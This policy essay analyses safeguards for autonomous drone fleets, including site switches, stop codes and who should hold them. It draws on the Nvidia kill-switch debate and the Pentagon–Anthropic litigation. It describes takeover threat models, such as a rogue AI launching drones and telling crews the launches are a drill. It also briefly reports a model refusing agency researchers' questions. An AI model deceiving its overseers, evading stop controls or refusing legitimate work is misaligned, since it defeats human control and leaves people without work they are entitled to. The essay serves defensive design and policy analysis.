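The number of drones that escape depends heavily on how quickly crews respond. If a crew on watch needs three minutes to reach the switch after the first unexpected launch, three drones escape from each site, or 300 in all. If 20 of the 100 sites have no crew, those 20 launch all their drones, and the total rises to 2,240. In the earlier example, where technicians removed batteries one by one, about 1,700 drones escaped even with five technicians at every site.

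The owners could go further and keep a steel safety pin in every warhead until a person pulls it. An AI could then launch the drones but not make them explode. Five technicians who each pull one pin a minute would need 20 minutes to arm a site, and an enemy missile might arrive sooner. In a crisis, commanders would probably order the pins pulled in advance.

The main drawback is the number of people needed. Keeping two people on watch around the clock at 100 sites takes about 840 staff, if each works 40 hours a week. Their presence also makes the sites easier for an enemy to find. But an enemy who storms a site and throws its switch disables 100 drones, while one who steals a central stop code might disable 10,000.

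A switch can't stop a drone that has already left, and it works only if the crew understands what is happening. An AI that controlled the operations centre could tell crews that the launches were a drill. The owners could counter this by telling crews to throw the switch whenever a launch surprises them, though this would cause some unnecessary stoppages.

Site switches and a stop receiver back each other up if they fail for different reasons. In the earlier model, the yearly risk with the separate stop path was 0.6 per cent. If crews used site switches to stop half of the takeovers that got past it, the risk would fall to 0.3 per cent. The gain would be smaller if both safeguards failed for the same reason, most likely that nobody realised in time that a takeover had begun.

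### Stop mechanisms as targets

SAC's objection that the enemy might trigger destruct charges has a modern counterpart in computer hardware. In August 2025 the US chip company Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement against proposals to build remote shut-off controls into the processors that run most AI. Nvidia called such controls a "gift to hackers and hostile actors" and a single point of failure, and compared a chip with one to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

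NVIDIA's best evidence is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government stored keys that let it read them. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA argues that the scheme also created central weak points and undermined users' trust. A store of 10,000 stop codes is the same kind of central weak point.

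Nvidia has a commercial interest in the argument, because foreign customers are less likely to buy chips that a US official might switch off. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the statement followed a summons from a Chinese regulator over alleged security risks in the company's chips. The security argument may still be right, but Nvidia's interest in it is a reason to look for independent support.

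Supporters of controls on chips dispute the comparison with secret back doors. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers had already argued in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security, that governments could build controls into chips without secret monitoring or insecure back doors. NVIDIA itself defends remote controls that the user chooses and operates, such as remote wipe on a phone. The drone fleet is closer to the phone than to the car in NVIDIA's example, because the owner knows about the stop receiver, pays for it and holds the codes.

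An enemy could still steal the stop codes. The thief couldn't use them to direct the drones but could ground the fleet, which in the middle of a war may be as bad for its owners as losing it. The owners can limit the damage by dividing the codes among several stores, making the codes land the drones rather than destroy them, and letting crews reset the drones on site, but a drone that lands behind enemy lines is still lost.

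How much the enemy gains also depends on what it could already do. If the drones need a radio link to get their targets approved, an enemy can already stop many of them by jamming. A stolen code is more dangerous because it works across the whole front at once, without continued jamming. For drones that can fight without a link, the stop receiver creates a new weakness, so the objection is strongest for the most autonomous drones, which are also the ones their owners can't otherwise recall.

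Owners with a strong rival may reasonably refuse a stop code that works in flight and rely instead on site switches and limited launch permissions. An enemy could then disable fewer drones at once, but these measures don't help with a drone that an AI has already launched. The case for in-flight stop codes is stronger the worse a seizure would be compared with a temporary grounding.

### Who should hold the stop power

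Weapons buyers have begun to ask whether sellers have a hidden way to disable the weapons. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid to Ukraine, politicians in several European countries asked whether Washington could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold them. The Pentagon office that runs the F-35 programme replied that the aircraft has no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said it was not remote-controlled.

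Nobody produced evidence of a hidden switch in the F-35. But buyers depend on the United States for spare parts, software and the mission data that helps the aircraft recognise enemy radars. Withholding these would not bring down an F-35 in flight, but it would gradually make the fleet less useful. A drone supplier could weaken a buyer's fleet in the same way, without a hidden switch.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, brought the question into court. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In response, the government declared the company a supply chain risk. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

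Anthropic answered that it had no such ability. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records Anthropic's evidence, which the government did not rebut. Once the Pentagon has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic can't access, alter or shut it down, and can't see what users ask it. Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The ban on autonomous warfare was a term in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

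The government's account of the danger changed. On 17 March Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a March hearing the government conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update its model on Pentagon systems without consent, though it said an audit was under way. In a declaration on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the court that its real concern was a "poisoned" update.

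On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority read that law as covering risks even without hostile intent, and accepted the concern that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The judges had evidence that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to the California order, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government one, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

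By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The appeals court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The case was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree.

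For the drone fleet, the evidence in the case separates a vendor's power to halt a deployed model from its power to shape the next one. A vendor with no link to a deployed model can't halt it, and neither can an intruder who breaks into the vendor. But whoever trains the next version can still decide what it will refuse to do. Such refusals are a stop power that the vendor uses in advance, without knowing the situation. They could be valuable against a human coup, and Forethought wants developers to adopt rules that stop their AI from helping with one. They could also make the model fail in a legitimate battle, which worried the appeals court. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute that when missions depend on a vendor's AI, the vendor creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses.

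Vendors would also be a poor choice to hold a live stop switch. A company that sold drones to ten countries would hold the stop codes of ten armed forces, and one break-in could ground all of their drones. If the rogue AI is the vendor's own, as in several of the takeovers above, it might have access to the switch from the start.

The operational commander knows most about the fleet but already controls the start orders, so adding the stop orders would let anyone who captured that office control both. A separate military stop office protects against a rogue AI as long as it doesn't rely on the hub's screens and software. It protects less well against a president or general who is staging a coup and can dismiss its staff. Courts and parliaments can resist such a leader, but they are slow. The California court took about six months to rule on a dispute that began in February, while the hypothetical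 fleet could destroy its targets in under three hours.

Legislators can act in advance by deciding who holds the stop keys and who can dismiss the holders. Suppose that five officers hold keys, any two of them can halt the fleet, and the legislature appoints two of the five and must consent before anyone removes those two. To prevent a halt, a plotter would have to win over or lock up four of the five. An enemy could ground the fleet by deceiving only two, so protecting and training the officers would matter as much as protecting the codes.

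In the United States, such an arrangement would need a statute to last. Forethought notes that American rules on autonomous weapons rest on a Pentagon directive, which the government could rescind at any time. If the stop office also rested on a directive, a leader planning to misuse the fleet could begin by abolishing it. Forethought thinks it is easier to add rules to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress must pass every year, than to pass a separate law.
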